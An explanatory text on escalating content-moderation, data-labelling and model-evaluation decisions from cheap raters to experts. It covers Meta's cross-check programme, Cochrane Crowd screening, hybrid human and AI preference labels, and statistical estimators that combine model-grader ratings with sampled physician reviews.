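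The lists have some justification. Meta told the Board that it was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules. Even at 99% accuracy, it would make a million mistakes a day, and it can't send every removal to a specialist. The basic rule for escalation also favours posts where a mistake would do more harm, and wrongly removing a president's post affects more readers than removing a post with ten views.

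But a harmful post also does more harm when it stays up in front of a large audience. Meta told the Board that it took more than five days on average to reach a decision on posts from listed users. A post that gets half of its remaining views each day gets 97% of its views within five days. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights* quotes the Board's finding that both routes had a "consistent backlog of cases". Posts under cross-check stayed visible while they waited for review, whereas in Lykouris and Weng's model a post that the software judges harmful stays offline while it waits.

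Meta told the Board that preventing wrongful removals mattered more than limiting views of violating posts, because of "the perception of censorship". The Board concluded that business concerns had shaped the programme more directly than human rights had. Meta also gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. Such a comparison would have been difficult because reviewers of listed accounts could apply exceptions that ordinary reviewers could not. Some posts may have stayed up because of this more generous standard, not because a specialist corrected a mistake.

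The Oversight Board made 32 recommendations about Meta's cross-check system. It wanted Meta to hide seriously harmful posts during review, hire enough reviewers for the workload, publish measures of accuracy and put users such as journalists ahead of business partners. In a March 2023 update to Clegg's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), Meta said it would adopt 11 recommendations in full and 15 in part. It was still assessing one and would take no further action on five.

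Meta agreed to use reviewers with the right language and regional knowledge wherever possible, and to separate business accounts from public-interest ones where it could. It refused to let users apply to join the lists, saying that bad actors would exploit the process. It also declined to require a second employee's approval for every addition, because that would take staff away from other urgent cases. The list-based system was still running in April 2024, when Meta renamed it Secondary Sensitive Entity Review.

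An AI lab could end up doing something similar if it sends physicians every answer that a large hospital customer complains about. Those complaints may be worth the physicians' time, but the lab should compare how many errors physicians find in those answers with how many they find in answers to everyone else.

### Outside experts and appeals

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, national regulators can designate organisations with expertise in a kind of illegal content, such as child abuse images or hate speech, as trusted flaggers. Platforms must prioritise their reports but still decide what to do about them. Experts therefore act at the start of review rather than the end, and can find posts that the classifier and ordinary users missed. A regulator can withdraw the status from an organisation that sends too many inaccurate reports. Meta has a similar voluntary scheme, which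 had more than 400 partner organisations when Meta responded to the Oversight Board.

Giving some reports priority makes others wait longer. Suppose trusted flaggers send 50 of the 260 cases that reach the specialist team each day. If the team always decides those first, it has time for only 150 of the other 210. After ten days the backlog is still 600 cases, but a new ordinary case waits four days instead of three.

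The Act also lets users challenge a decision by complaining to the platform, which may not decide the complaint using automation alone. Users can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, but that body's decision does not bind the platform.

The rate at which a dispute body overturns a platform's decisions does not show how often the platform is wrong, because users choose which decisions to challenge. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 10% of the removals are mistakes. If users challenge 2% of the mistaken removals and 0.2% of the correct ones, the dispute body receives 2,000 valid complaints and 1,800 invalid ones. A body that never errs would overturn 53% of these decisions. If the number of invalid complaints fell by half, the overturn rate would rise to 69%, although the platform's decisions had not changed.

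Meta estimates that more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct in the third quarter of 2025, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*. Meta also says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. These estimates are consistent because Meta removes less than 1% of what people post, but the 0.1% figure is a poor measure of how reliable its removals are.

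Overturn rates and the accuracy of removals don't measure how many harmful posts stay up. Users can appeal if the platform refuses to remove a post they reported, but if nobody flagged the post, they have no decision to appeal. Finding these errors requires a random sample, as it does for smears that a laboratory has read as negative. Meta labels samples of content to estimate the share of views that go to violating posts. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, its estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes in the review process, which altered how people labelled the samples.

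A lab that retrains its physicians or rewrites its rubric should have the physicians judge some old answers again before concluding that its model has become worse. Meta plans to use AI to help with these measurements. If the models that label the samples miss the same kinds of posts as the models that enforce the rules, the estimate will leave those posts out.

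## Crowd first, expert second in data labelling

A data-labelling project can put the same question to several people because its items do no harm while they wait, whereas a moderation queue usually gives each post to one reviewer at a time. In cascaded annotation, several generalists label an item independently, and a stopping rule sets how many must agree before the label is final. An expert labels any item that remains unsettled.

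Suppose a lab wants yes-or-no labels for 10,000 answers. Each generalist has a 0.10 chance of error, the errors are independent, and any disagreement goes to a physician.

| Identical votes required | Answers escalated | Wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 100 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 10 |
| 4 | 3,438 | 1 |

Each extra vote removes most of the remaining errors but sends more answers to physicians. With only 500 physician reviews, the lab could not check every disagreement even under the two-vote rule, so it would have to prioritize those where a mistake would be most serious. Actual results would be worse than the last column shows, because when raters share a mistake they agree with one another, and the answer never reaches a physician.

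### Cochrane Crowd

Cochrane is an international organisation that produces systematic reviews, which gather and combine the studies on a medical question. Most of its reviews rely on randomised controlled trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. Finding these trials is tedious. Only about 4% of the records in a broad search of one large database are trials, according to *Machine learning for identifying Randomized Controlled Trials* (Marshall, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2018).

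Since 2016, volunteers have sorted these records on a website called Cochrane Crowd. *Working with a new kind of team* (Noel-Storr, 2019) describes the process. After 20 practice records, a volunteer reads a title and abstract and chooses "trial", "reject" or "unsure". The label becomes final when four volunteers in a row give the same answer. The first disagreement or "unsure" immediately sends the record to a resolver, who decides alone.

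Resolvers are contributors who have been exceptionally accurate on a task or have long experience screening for Cochrane. Ordinary volunteers can also earn "expert" status after 1,000 very accurate classifications with few "unsure" answers, which gives their votes more weight. Both roles depend on a person's record rather than a medical degree, so a resolver is closer to a proven generalist than a domain expert. An AI lab could promote its best generalists in the same way and save its physicians for questions that need medical knowledge.

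To test the crowd, Cochrane had experienced screeners separately classify a month's 6,041 records. The crowd missed 4 trials and wrongly accepted 58 other records, which gives a sensitivity of 99.1% and a specificity of 99.0%. These figures imply that the set contained about 440 trials, so about 12% of the records the crowd accepted were not trials. Wrongly accepted records are less serious than missed trials, because reviewers can discard them when they read the papers but may never see a trial that the crowd rejected.

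Resolvers had to settle about 15% of records. Noel-Storr, Dooley and colleagues (2021) later evaluated three such tasks in *An evaluation of Cochrane Crowd found that crowdsourcing produced accurate results*. Resolvers settled 16.6% to 19.7% of records in those tasks, and sensitivity ranged from 97.7% to 99.7%.

If each record's four volunteers erred independently 4% of the time and never answered "unsure", about 15% of records would go to a resolver. All four would make the same mistake on only about one record in 400,000. The crowd's 62 errors must therefore have come almost entirely from resolvers or from records that led several volunteers to the same mistake.

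The task suits a crowd because each record has a right answer, and abstracts often reveal it with phrases such as "randomly assigned". Noel-Storr warns that subjective questions will not work well. The volunteers are also unusually well prepared. By January 2026 more than 39,000 people had joined, and 46% had a postgraduate education, according to the slides for Noel-Storr's talk *Cochrane Crowd* (2026). About a quarter were completely new to health research. A lab that hires generalists at $16 an hour should test them before assuming they will reach 99% accuracy.

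A classifier now screens most records before the volunteers do. Thomas, McDonald and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning reduced workload with minimal risk of missing studies*, trained it on 280,620 records that the crowd had labelled. They set its threshold to keep 99% of the trials in a separate collection. At that threshold, only about 8% of the records it kept from the collection were trials. They then tested it on 44,007 records of studies in published Cochrane reviews, and it kept all but 224 (99.5%). Records with very short abstracts go straight to the crowd.

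By 2019 the classifier was handling about 70% of incoming records and leaving the harder ones to the volunteers. A rise in the share that goes to resolvers would therefore not necessarily mean that the volunteers had become worse.

### When the resolver makes the mistakes

A crowd does less well when it has to judge whether a study is relevant to a particular topic. In *Crowdsourcing citation-screening in a mixed-studies systematic review* (2021), Noel-Storr, Redmond and colleagues asked 78 volunteers to screen 9,546 records for a review about training staff to monitor babies' heart rates during labour. The decision on a record became final after three matching votes. The review team screened the same records and eventually included 50 studies.

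The crowd found 42 of the 50, a sensitivity of 84%. In all eight missed cases, at least one volunteer had voted "unsure" or disagreed with the others, so the record was correctly escalated to the resolver, who wrongly rejected it. The randomised trial *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* found that lone screeners were similarly fallible.

The researchers repeated the task with 85 new volunteers and two independent resolvers, keeping a record if either resolver wanted it. This time the crowd found 48 of the 50 studies, and the resolvers rejected none of those that reached them. The second round took more resolver time, because two resolvers judged 889 records each, whereas one had judged 677 in the first round. That is 2.6 times as many judgements. A lab where one physician settles each disagreement could get a second opinion only on rejections, since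 a wrong rejection was the serious mistake here.

Both studies missed in the second round had been among the eight missed in the first. The first crowd had doubts about them, but the second rejected them unanimously, so no resolver saw them. Whether a record was escalated depended on which three people happened to read it. The website highlights relevant terms for every rater, which can lead them all to make the same mistake. Noel-Storr and colleagues suspect that the highlighting contributed to the error, because one of the two records had a single highlighted word and the other had none.

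The crowd finished in 33 hours of elapsed time and the review team in 410, but volunteers took longer per record, averaging 6.06 seconds to the team's 3.97. Most records went to three volunteers and each went to at least two team members, so the crowd worked about 48 hours in total and the team about 21. Crowdsourcing saved the experts' time and shortened the wait, but a lab that pays its raters would pay for more than twice as many hours.

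A crowd can also serve as a coarse filter. *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID-19-related Cochrane Rapid Reviews* reports that volunteers screened 5,606 records for a review of quarantine. They kept 45 of the 47 relevant studies but also 1,617 irrelevant ones. The crowd removed 70% of the records, but reviewers still had 1,662 to read.

### Choosing between human and AI labels

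Cochrane's records have right answers, but many of the labels used to train chatbots record a preference. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and chooses the one they think is better. A lab trains a reward model on thousands of these choices, then uses the model's scores for new answers to train the chatbot. Raters may disagree because one of them is wrong or because they want different things, and an expert can settle only the first kind of disagreement.

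Miranda, Wang and colleagues studied which of these choices to leave to an AI model in *Hybrid Preferences* (2025). They built MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs of answers labelled by both people and GPT-4. Miranda writes in an article about the project, also titled *Hybrid preferences* (2024), that the team recruited crowdworkers through Prolific.

Their system, HyPER, chooses a whole mixture of labels at once, because the value of one label in training depends on the others. It works in three steps:

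1. The researchers make many versions of the data set, each with human labels on some pairs and GPT-4 labels on the rest. They train a reward model on each version and score it on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.
2. They fit a formula (a quadratic regression) that predicts the score from the kinds of pairs that went to people. For example, it counts how many had long prompts or two very similar answers.
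3. They generate new mixtures, use the formula to predict each one's score without training a reward model, and choose the mixture with the highest prediction.

On MultiPref, a mixture with about 37% human labels beat an all-human data set. Across the tests, the chosen mixtures beat all-human and all-AI labels by 7–13% on RewardBench, but by only 2–3% when the reward model had to pick the best of several answers, which is closer to how a lab would use it. The larger figure may overstate the benefit because HyPER chose its mixtures to score well on RewardBench. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) later compared 31 reward models and found that raising an already high RewardBench score did not reliably improve scores on other tests.

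Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a person, while the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for the model. This fits the basic rule that the gap between two raters' error rates matters more than difficulty. But most of the human raters were not specialists in the prompt's subject. On a complex medical question, a physician might have a large advantage over GPT-4 where a crowdworker had none. HyPER chooses between people and a model, so its results do not show which pairs need a domain expert.

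HyPER also has a high starting cost, because Miranda and colleagues first had to collect human labels for all of MultiPref to learn which pairs benefit from them. The savings come later, if the same pattern holds in new data. The researchers found that it held in other preference data sets.

### When AI helped to make the reference labels

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI used human labels to guide AI ones. Fewer than 20 trained annotators labelled a core set of pairs. They could use search engines and AI assistants, but were responsible for the final choice. For each new pair, the system found similar pairs in the core set and showed up to eight of them, with their human labels, to several language models, which then voted. The researchers trained a reward model on the results, found where it disagreed with the human labels, and collected more pairs of that kind. They repeated this eight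 times.

To compare methods, they relabelled the core set in four ways and measured how often each agreed with the original human labels:

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human curation and similar examples | 93% | 84% |

The guided AI could have matched the reference labels partly by repeating the original annotators' mistakes or taste. Those annotators had used AI tools, including some of the models that later did the AI labelling, and the examples that guided the AI came from the core set. The guided AI's closer match to the reference labels therefore doesn't establish that it is more accurate than unaided people.

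A small error rate in the reference labels could reverse the ranking. Suppose the reference is wrong on 10 of 100 objective pairs, and the guided AI repeats all 10 mistakes while the unaided people avoid them. The AI, which agrees with the reference on 93 pairs, would then be right on 83, while the people, who agree with it on 81, would be right on 91. With the same pattern of mistakes, the two methods would be equally accurate if the reference were wrong on 6% of pairs. This is the worst case, and the true pattern is probably less extreme, but agreement rates alone can't rule it out.

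The core set also leaves out some hard cases. Annotators prioritized objective pairs with little controversy and discarded pairs they could not decide, which a cascade would send to an expert. Liu and colleagues say that some pairs were too difficult for anyone but a domain expert, and that AI with tools was the only practical option unless they paid for an expert. The 93% figure is therefore weak evidence of how guided AI compares with a specialist.

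Better evidence for human guidance comes from tests outside the core set. In one experiment, the researchers trained reward models on human-checked data and compared the models' average benchmark scores. When the checkers saw only the conversation and the two answers, their work raised the score by 0.4 points. Giving them AI-written notes on what a good answer needed raised it by 1.1, and the full procedure with search and AI tools raised it by 3.2. Many benchmark labels are themselves partly machine-made, so this evidence isn't fully independent either, but it suggests that a lab should give its generalists good guidance and tools before it pays for experts. Skywork's labels cost $0.10 to $0.70 each, so the $50 spent on one physician review would buy at least 71 of them.

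A lab could test whether guided AI is accurate by having physicians label an audit sample without seeing any AI output. The sample would include the pairs that generalists found impossible.

### Confidence thresholds with a guarantee

A model grader can also escalate when its confidence is low, but a stated confidence of 0.9 does not mean the grader is right 90% of the time. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025) use data to set the confidence threshold so that the verdicts a model keeps will agree with people at a rate the user chooses. If the first model's confidence is below its threshold, a stronger model judges the item, with its own threshold set in the same way.

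Suppose a lab wants at least 90% agreement with physicians and accepts a 5% risk that the procedure will choose a threshold that falls short. It collects 500 answers with physicians' verdicts, called the calibration set, and starts with a strict threshold:

| Confidence threshold | Calibration answers above it | Disagreements | Upper limit on disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 8 (4.0%) | 7.1% |
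| 0.90 | 300 | 20 (6.7%) | 9.6% |
| 0.85 | 360 | 30 (8.3%) | 11.1% |

The upper limit allows for chance in a small sample. The lab lowers the threshold only while this limit stays below 10%, so it stops at 0.90 and rejects 0.85, even though the observed disagreement there is only 8.3%. The grader then keeps about 60% of its verdicts and escalates the rest, about 4,000 of 10,000 answers.

In this example, calibration would use all 500 physician reviews in the lab's budget. The lab could use a smaller set, but it would need at least 29 answers above the threshold, with no disagreements, to support a 90% guarantee at this level of risk. Fewer calibration answers generally mean a stricter threshold and more escalation.

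The guarantee assumes that new answers resemble the calibration set. A new version of the chatbot might write wrong answers more persuasively, which could raise the grader's confidence in mistakes it used to mark as uncertain. Thomas and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem when their classifier, trained on recent records, missed older trials more often. Recalibrating after each update requires more expert labels.

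Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies to the accepted verdicts as a whole rather than to each topic. If 95% of them concern diet and exercise, agreement with physicians could be 92% on those and only 55% on drug doses, and the total would still exceed 90%. The lab could calibrate drug doses separately, but it would need another set of physician labels. The guarantee also covers only agreement with the physicians, so it doesn't protect against their mistakes.

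### A production system with a review budget

Jung and colleagues' method fixes the level of agreement and lets the number of escalations vary. The online furniture retailer Wayfair does the reverse. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Wayfair checks whether a photograph can serve as a product's main image. The photograph must satisfy 11 rules, some objective, such as having no added text, and some subjective, such as keeping the product as the main focus.

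The system can use a language model with or without extra reasoning, or send the image to a person. A small program, trained on 6,550 images that people had labelled, estimates each version's chance of being right. The system uses extra reasoning only if the expected gain in accuracy exceeds the extra cost multiplied by a weight that rises when spending goes over budget. If both versions look unreliable, a person decides. The researchers set the thresholds on another 1,403 images to keep human review under 20%.

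On 1,405 test images, the system sent 21.7% to people, slightly over budget, and reached 82.8% accuracy. This score counts every human-reviewed image as correct. On the images it handled alone, the system was about 78% accurate. If reviewers erred on a tenth of their images, overall accuracy would fall to 80.6%.

Selecting which images to send to people still helped. The model without reasoning scored 68.0% alone, and sending people a random 21.7% of images would have raised that to only about 75%. A simpler rule based on the models' stated confidence did almost as well as the new system, reaching 82.0% accuracy with 20.0% of images reviewed. The new system's main advantage over this rule was its lower computing cost. It saved 66.2% of the cost of always using reasoning, while the rule saved 55.2%.

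The results for individual rules show that escalating only disagreements can miss errors. On whether the product was the main focus, the two versions of the model disagreed on about 17.7% of images. Both were wrong on another 17.4%, and because the rule is pass-or-fail, they gave the same verdict on those images, so none would have been escalated. Both versions used the same underlying model, so a lab that wants to use agreement to decide what to escalate should choose graders that are less alike.

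The two versions failed on the same image only for the five subjective rules, never for the six objective ones. Lyu and colleagues note that human reviewers sometimes disagree on the subjective rules too. Wayfair can use the reviewed images to clarify those rules.

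## Estimating a model's score from many cheap ratings and a few expert ones

Wayfair needs a correct verdict on every photograph, but a lab comparing two versions of a medical chatbot may need only an average, such as the share of answers that physicians would accept. The lab can tolerate wrong verdicts on single answers if it knows how far they shift the average. A few hundred expert ratings can be enough to estimate that shift, but the lab has to choose which answers the experts rate differently than it would for escalation.

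### Why the average of the cheap ratings misleads

Suppose a model grader gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and a lab uses its answers as the key. Models A and B both get those 80 right, but A also gets 5 of the others right and B gets 10. Each extra right answer contradicts the key, so A scores 95 and B scores 90, although B is better. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that the ranking always reverses on yes-or-no questions if the models are right wherever the grader is right.

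Their test with real models had a milder result. They used Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which that model was right 79% of the time. The order of the top ten models changed a great deal but did not reverse. Mistakes distort the order when they favour some models over others. A simulated grader that was right only 60% of the time, but made its mistakes at random, kept the order almost intact.

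A high rate of agreement with experts doesn't rule out such mistakes. A grader that agrees with experts on 95% of answers can still raise or lower a model's score by 5 points. It might raise one model's score and lower another's, so the lab could be sure which model was better only if their scores differed by more than 10 points. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives an example in which a real model grader that had "substantial agreement" with people produced a difference that looked highly significant but did not exist.

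### Adding the expert's corrections

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, use an estimator that keeps the cheap rating of every item and corrects it with a sample of expert ratings. Let *G* be the cheap rating and *H* the expert's rating, each 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for a faulty one. The lab decides at random whether to ask the expert about an item, with a probability *π* that it sets beforehand. Let *ξ* be 1 if it asks and 0 if it does not. The item then contributes

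Δ = *G* + (*H* − *G*) × *ξ*/*π*,

and the estimated score is the average of Δ over all the items.

Suppose a grader accepts 9,000 of 10,000 chatbot answers, and physicians rate a random 500 of the 10,000, so *π* is 0.05. They reject 40 answers that the grader accepted and accept 10 that it rejected. Each disagreement represents 20 answers, so the lab subtracts 800 from the grader's total and adds 200. The estimate is 8,400 acceptable answers, or 84%.

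A single contribution can look absurd. For example, a faulty answer that the grader accepted and a physician rejected contributes 1 − 20 = −19. But each such answer is matched, on average, by 19 other faulty answers that the grader accepted and no physician checked, each contributing 1. Together the 20 contribute 0, the correct total for 20 faulty answers.

The same reasoning holds for any *π* above zero. The expert rates the item with probability *π*, and the correction is then multiplied by 1/*π*, so *ξ*/*π* averages 1. The average of Δ is therefore *G* + (*H* − *G*) = *H*. The cheap rating cancels out, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the grader is, though a bad grader makes it less precise.

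*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a related method that lets a lab check its results while ratings are still coming in. In one simulation, every grader's ratings were shifted upwards. In another, all the graders failed on the same items, about 8% of the total. The method's error guarantees held in both because they depend on the random audits, not on the graders' accuracy.

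Neither method corrects mistakes that the physicians share.

### Why experts can't see only the doubtful items

As *Collaborative Adaptive Labeling with Imperfect Labelers and Selective Expert Escalation* notes, labs increasingly evaluate models with a cascade in which experts rate only the difficult cases. This makes sense if the aim is to correct those cases, but the average score will be biased if the lab then treats the remaining ratings as correct.

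Suppose the grader is confident about 8,000 of the 10,000 answers and accepts them all, although 400 are faulty. It is doubtful about the other 2,000, of which physicians would accept 900. The true number of acceptable answers is 7,600 + 900 = 8,500, for a score of 85%. If physicians rate only doubtful answers, the lab learns that about 900 of these are acceptable, adds the 8,000 and reports 89%. In the estimator, *π* would be zero for the confident group, and weighting cannot correct for answers that had no chance of being selected.

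The bias can also change from one version of the chatbot to the next. If more persuasive wording moved 200 faulty answers from the doubtful group to the confident one, the lab would report 91%, even though the chatbot had not improved. Dorner and colleagues raise a similar concern about the confidence thresholds of Jung, Brahman and Choi, noting that abstention can bias the score if a grader's tendency to abstain is related to how well the model performs.

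The lab can still concentrate on the doubtful answers if it also samples some of the others. With 500 reviews, it could send physicians 300 of the 2,000 doubtful answers and 200 of the 8,000 confident ones. Physicians would find about 10 faulty answers among the 200. Each represents 40 faulty answers in the full 8,000, so the lab would subtract about 400 from its count of good answers and arrive at a score of roughly 85%. The 10% re-read of negative smears serves the same purpose, because it also checks some slides that nobody doubted.

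### How often to ask the expert

The simplest policy gives every item the same chance of an expert rating. If that chance is too low, the few corrections make the estimate erratic, and if it is too high, the lab can afford to rate few items. Let *V* be the variance of the expert's ratings, which is 0.25 if half the answers are acceptable and smaller otherwise. Let *M* be the average squared difference between the two ratings, which for yes-or-no ratings is simply the share of items on which they disagree. For *T* items, the expected squared error of the estimate is

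(*V* − *M* + *M*/*π*) / *T*.

If the expert rated everything, *π* would be 1 and the error would be *V*/*T*. The rest of the error comes from relying on the cheap rating, and it grows as the two ratings disagree more and as the expert rates fewer items.

Let *k* be the price of a cheap rating divided by the price of an expert one. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the best fixed rate for any budget is

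*π* = √(*k* × *M* / (*V* − *M*)),

as long as *M* is less than *V*/(1 + *k*). Otherwise the expert should rate every item, and the cheap ratings are not worth buying.

Suppose half the answers are acceptable (*V* = 0.25), a physician's review costs $50, and a cheap rating costs 50 cents (*k* = 0.01). Physicians alone could rate 500 answers for $25,000, with a margin of error of ±4.4 percentage points. The table shows what the same precision costs when the lab uses both kinds of rating.

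| Disagreement | Share the physician rates | Cheap ratings | Physician reviews | Total cost | Share of $25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 2,400 | 120 | $7,200 | 29% |
| 10% | 8% | 2,750 | 225 | $12,600 | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 2,100 | 420 | $22,050 | 88% |

In the first row, the formula gives √(0.01 × 0.05/0.20) = 0.05. The lab could instead spend the full $25,000 on a more precise estimate. That would buy 8,333 cheap ratings and about 417 physician reviews, and the margin of error would fall from 4.4 points to 2.4.

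The savings shrink quickly as the grader and the physician disagree more often. A grader that disagrees with the physician on 20% of answers saves only an eighth of the cost, and one that disagrees on more than 24.75% saves nothing. This is a demanding standard, given that a coin toss would disagree on 50%.

The lab can lower the cost by converting the grader's verdicts into probabilities, as Angelopoulos and colleagues did before some of their tests. In the last row, if the grader errs equally often in both directions, physicians accept 80% of the answers it accepts and 20% of those it rejects. Replacing its ratings of 1 and 0 with 0.8 and 0.2 lowers the average squared difference from 0.20 to 0.16 and the cost from 88% to 74%. At 5% disagreement, the same change lowers the cost by only about one percentage point.

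Some of the disagreement between the grader and the physicians comes from the physicians' own errors. If each physician is wrong about 13% of the time, as the HealthBench disagreements roughly imply, even a perfect grader would disagree with a single physician that often. With that grader's raw verdicts, the cost could fall only to about 62%. A lab with disappointing savings should measure how often two physicians disagree before it tries to improve the grader.

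### Asking more often about harder items

If the grader is more reliable on some items than on others, a fixed rate wastes expert ratings on the easy ones. Let *u* be the squared difference that the lab expects between the two ratings of a particular item. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the best policy sets

*π* = *γ* × √*u*,

with a maximum of 1. If no item reaches the maximum, *γ* is √(*k* / (*V* − *M*)). If the grader is so unreliable on some items that the expert should rate them all, a computer can find the cut-off by trying a range of values.

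Because of the square root, nine times as much disagreement justifies only three times as many expert reviews. Suppose the grader disagrees with physicians on 1% of answers about diet and 9% of answers about drug doses, with equal numbers of each. Overall disagreement is 5%, as in the first row of the table. Physicians should rate 2.2% of the diet answers and 6.7% of the dose answers, which lowers the study's cost from 29% to 24% of what an expert-only study would cost.

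The benefit is larger when mistakes are concentrated in a small group of answers. If the grader disagrees with physicians on 1% of the easy answers, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and on 41% of the hard ones, overall disagreement is still 5%. Physicians should then rate 2.2% of the easy answers and 14.3% of the hard ones, and the cost falls to 16%. The lab could match 500 physician reviews with about 61.

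This policy requires knowing where the grader is likely to be wrong. If the lab thinks a group of answers is almost certainly safe and samples 0.5% of it, each mistake a physician finds there counts as 200 answers. In a set of 10,000, one such mistake would lower the score by 2 points. The estimate would still be right on average, but any single estimate could be far off. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the loss of precision is limited as long as the lab does not underestimate the error on items where the grader does badly. The lab can reduce the risk by setting a minimum sampling rate, though physicians would then review some extra easy items.

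### What the experiments found

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both policies on data sets in which every item already had a cheap and an expensive rating, so they could compare each estimate with the true average. One test estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in Chatbot Arena, where two models answer the same prompt. Both raters in this test were AI models. The expensive rating was the majority of ten verdicts by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one came from Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model that the researchers had trained to predict Gemini's verdicts.

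They took the quantities in the formulas from comparisons between other models. With these values, the policy that varied the sampling rate needed about 40% of the usual budget to bring the typical error down to 5 percentage points. They then kept only the comparisons in the top and bottom quarters of Gemma's certainty. On this subset, the policy needed about 50% of the usual budget, but its advantage over the fixed rate was larger, as the theory predicts when difficulty varies more.

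A lab evaluating a new kind of task won't have figures from earlier comparisons, so Angelopoulos and colleagues also tried buying expensive ratings for the first 200 items and estimating the quantities from those. Both policies still had lower error than expensive ratings alone, but the reduction was smaller. The 200 ratings also count towards the final score, but they would use up 40% of a budget of 500 physician reviews before the lab could begin to economise.

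Results with human experts varied. In one test, people judged whether a system's answers were correct and whether a source document supported them, while the cheap rater judged only whether the document supported them. Both policies helped, but varying the rate was little better than keeping it fixed. In another test, people judged whether summaries in several languages were faithful to the original text. The cheap rater was inaccurate, and the savings were small even when the researchers gave the policy perfect information about where the cheap rater would be wrong.

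On most of the other data, perfect information of this kind would have saved much more than the policy did. The cheap rater's stated confidence predicted its mistakes poorly. A lab should therefore start with a fixed rate, which requires only an estimate of overall disagreement, and vary the rate once it has evidence that it can predict where its cheap rater fails.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues ask how many expert ratings any such method can save, even if cheap ratings are free and unlimited. The answer depends on *ρ*, the correlation between the cheap and expert ratings. For yes-or-no ratings of randomly chosen items, they prove that no unbiased method can make each expert rating worth more than

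1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

ratings in an expert-only study. This covers methods that use only the ratings and ignore the content of the items. With a *ρ*² of 0.5, each expert rating is worth at most two.

Their main theorem is that *ρ*² cannot exceed 0.5 if the grader agrees with the experts on at least half of the answers, but no more often than the model under test gives an acceptable answer. Such a grader makes at least as many mistakes as the model it judges, and it can save at most half of the expert ratings.

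For example, suppose a chatbot gives 900 acceptable answers and 100 faulty ones, and the grader misjudges 100 of the 1,000. In the most favourable case, it catches every faulty answer and wrongly rejects 100 acceptable ones, so half of its 200 rejections are mistakes. Here *ρ*² is 0.44, and each expert rating is worth at most 1.8 expert ratings used without the grader. If the grader errs equally often on acceptable and faulty answers, the limit is 1.6.

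The study that cost 29% of the expert-only price does not meet the theorem's condition, because its chatbot was wrong on half of the answers and its grader on only 5%. Dorner and colleagues also prove a more general limit. If the grader makes *ε* times as many mistakes as the model, each expert rating is worth at most 2/*ε* expert ratings used without the grader. Here *ε* is 0.1, so the limit is 20. The correlation between the grader's and the experts' ratings sets a tighter limit of about 5.3 if the grader's errors are evenly divided between right and wrong answers. The design in the table replaced 500 physician reviews with 120, a factor of 4.2.

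The same grader would save less as the chatbot improved. If it still disagreed with physicians on 5% of answers, the cost would rise from 29% to 41% when the chatbot's score reached 80%, and to 66% when it reached 90%. At 95%, the chatbot would make as many mistakes as the grader, and the grader's raw verdicts would save nothing. This is a problem for labs because they most need a precise score when a new model is only slightly better than an already good predecessor.

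In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the factor usually stayed below two even when the theorem did not require it. On MMLU it was often much lower. It exceeded two only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Using a grader's stated probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped, but the factor remained below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the factor was calculated separately for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, with Claude judging the weaker GPT-4, it exceeded two in only six. The theorem concerns relative accuracy, so it applies equally to newer models and graders.

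A lab can escape the limit if judging an answer is much easier than writing it, because the limit depends on how accurately the grader judges. A grader with a physician's rubric, for example, may catch mistakes it would have made itself. A lab with plenty of expert ratings can also train a specialised grader, as Angelopoulos and colleagues did with Gemma, which may help explain their larger savings.

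Adding more general-purpose graders is less promising. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared a panel of 32 models with people on three language tasks whose items had been labeled by many people. The panel reproduced the spread of human labels only about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Extrapolating from their data, Li and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would improve on this by at most about 6%.

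### Crowdworkers as the cheap raters

The limit also applies to groups of human generalists. If their majority verdict is less accurate than the model under test, their ratings can at best halve the number of expert ratings needed. Generalists also cost more than a model grader. At $5 a rating, *k* would be 0.1 instead of 0.01. With 5% disagreement and half the answers acceptable, the best design would cost 53% of an expert-only study instead of 29%.

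Meta uses a different method to combine crowd and expert labels. *Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels* (Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg, 2026) presents Maven, a statistical model that learns how crowd labels relate to expert labels and estimates the missing expert ones. Maven works on yes-or-no tasks. It uses the order in which the evaluated model ranks items instead of the raw scores, so it can handle models whose scores follow very different patterns. Filling in the missing labels also lets a company calculate several measures of performance from the same data.

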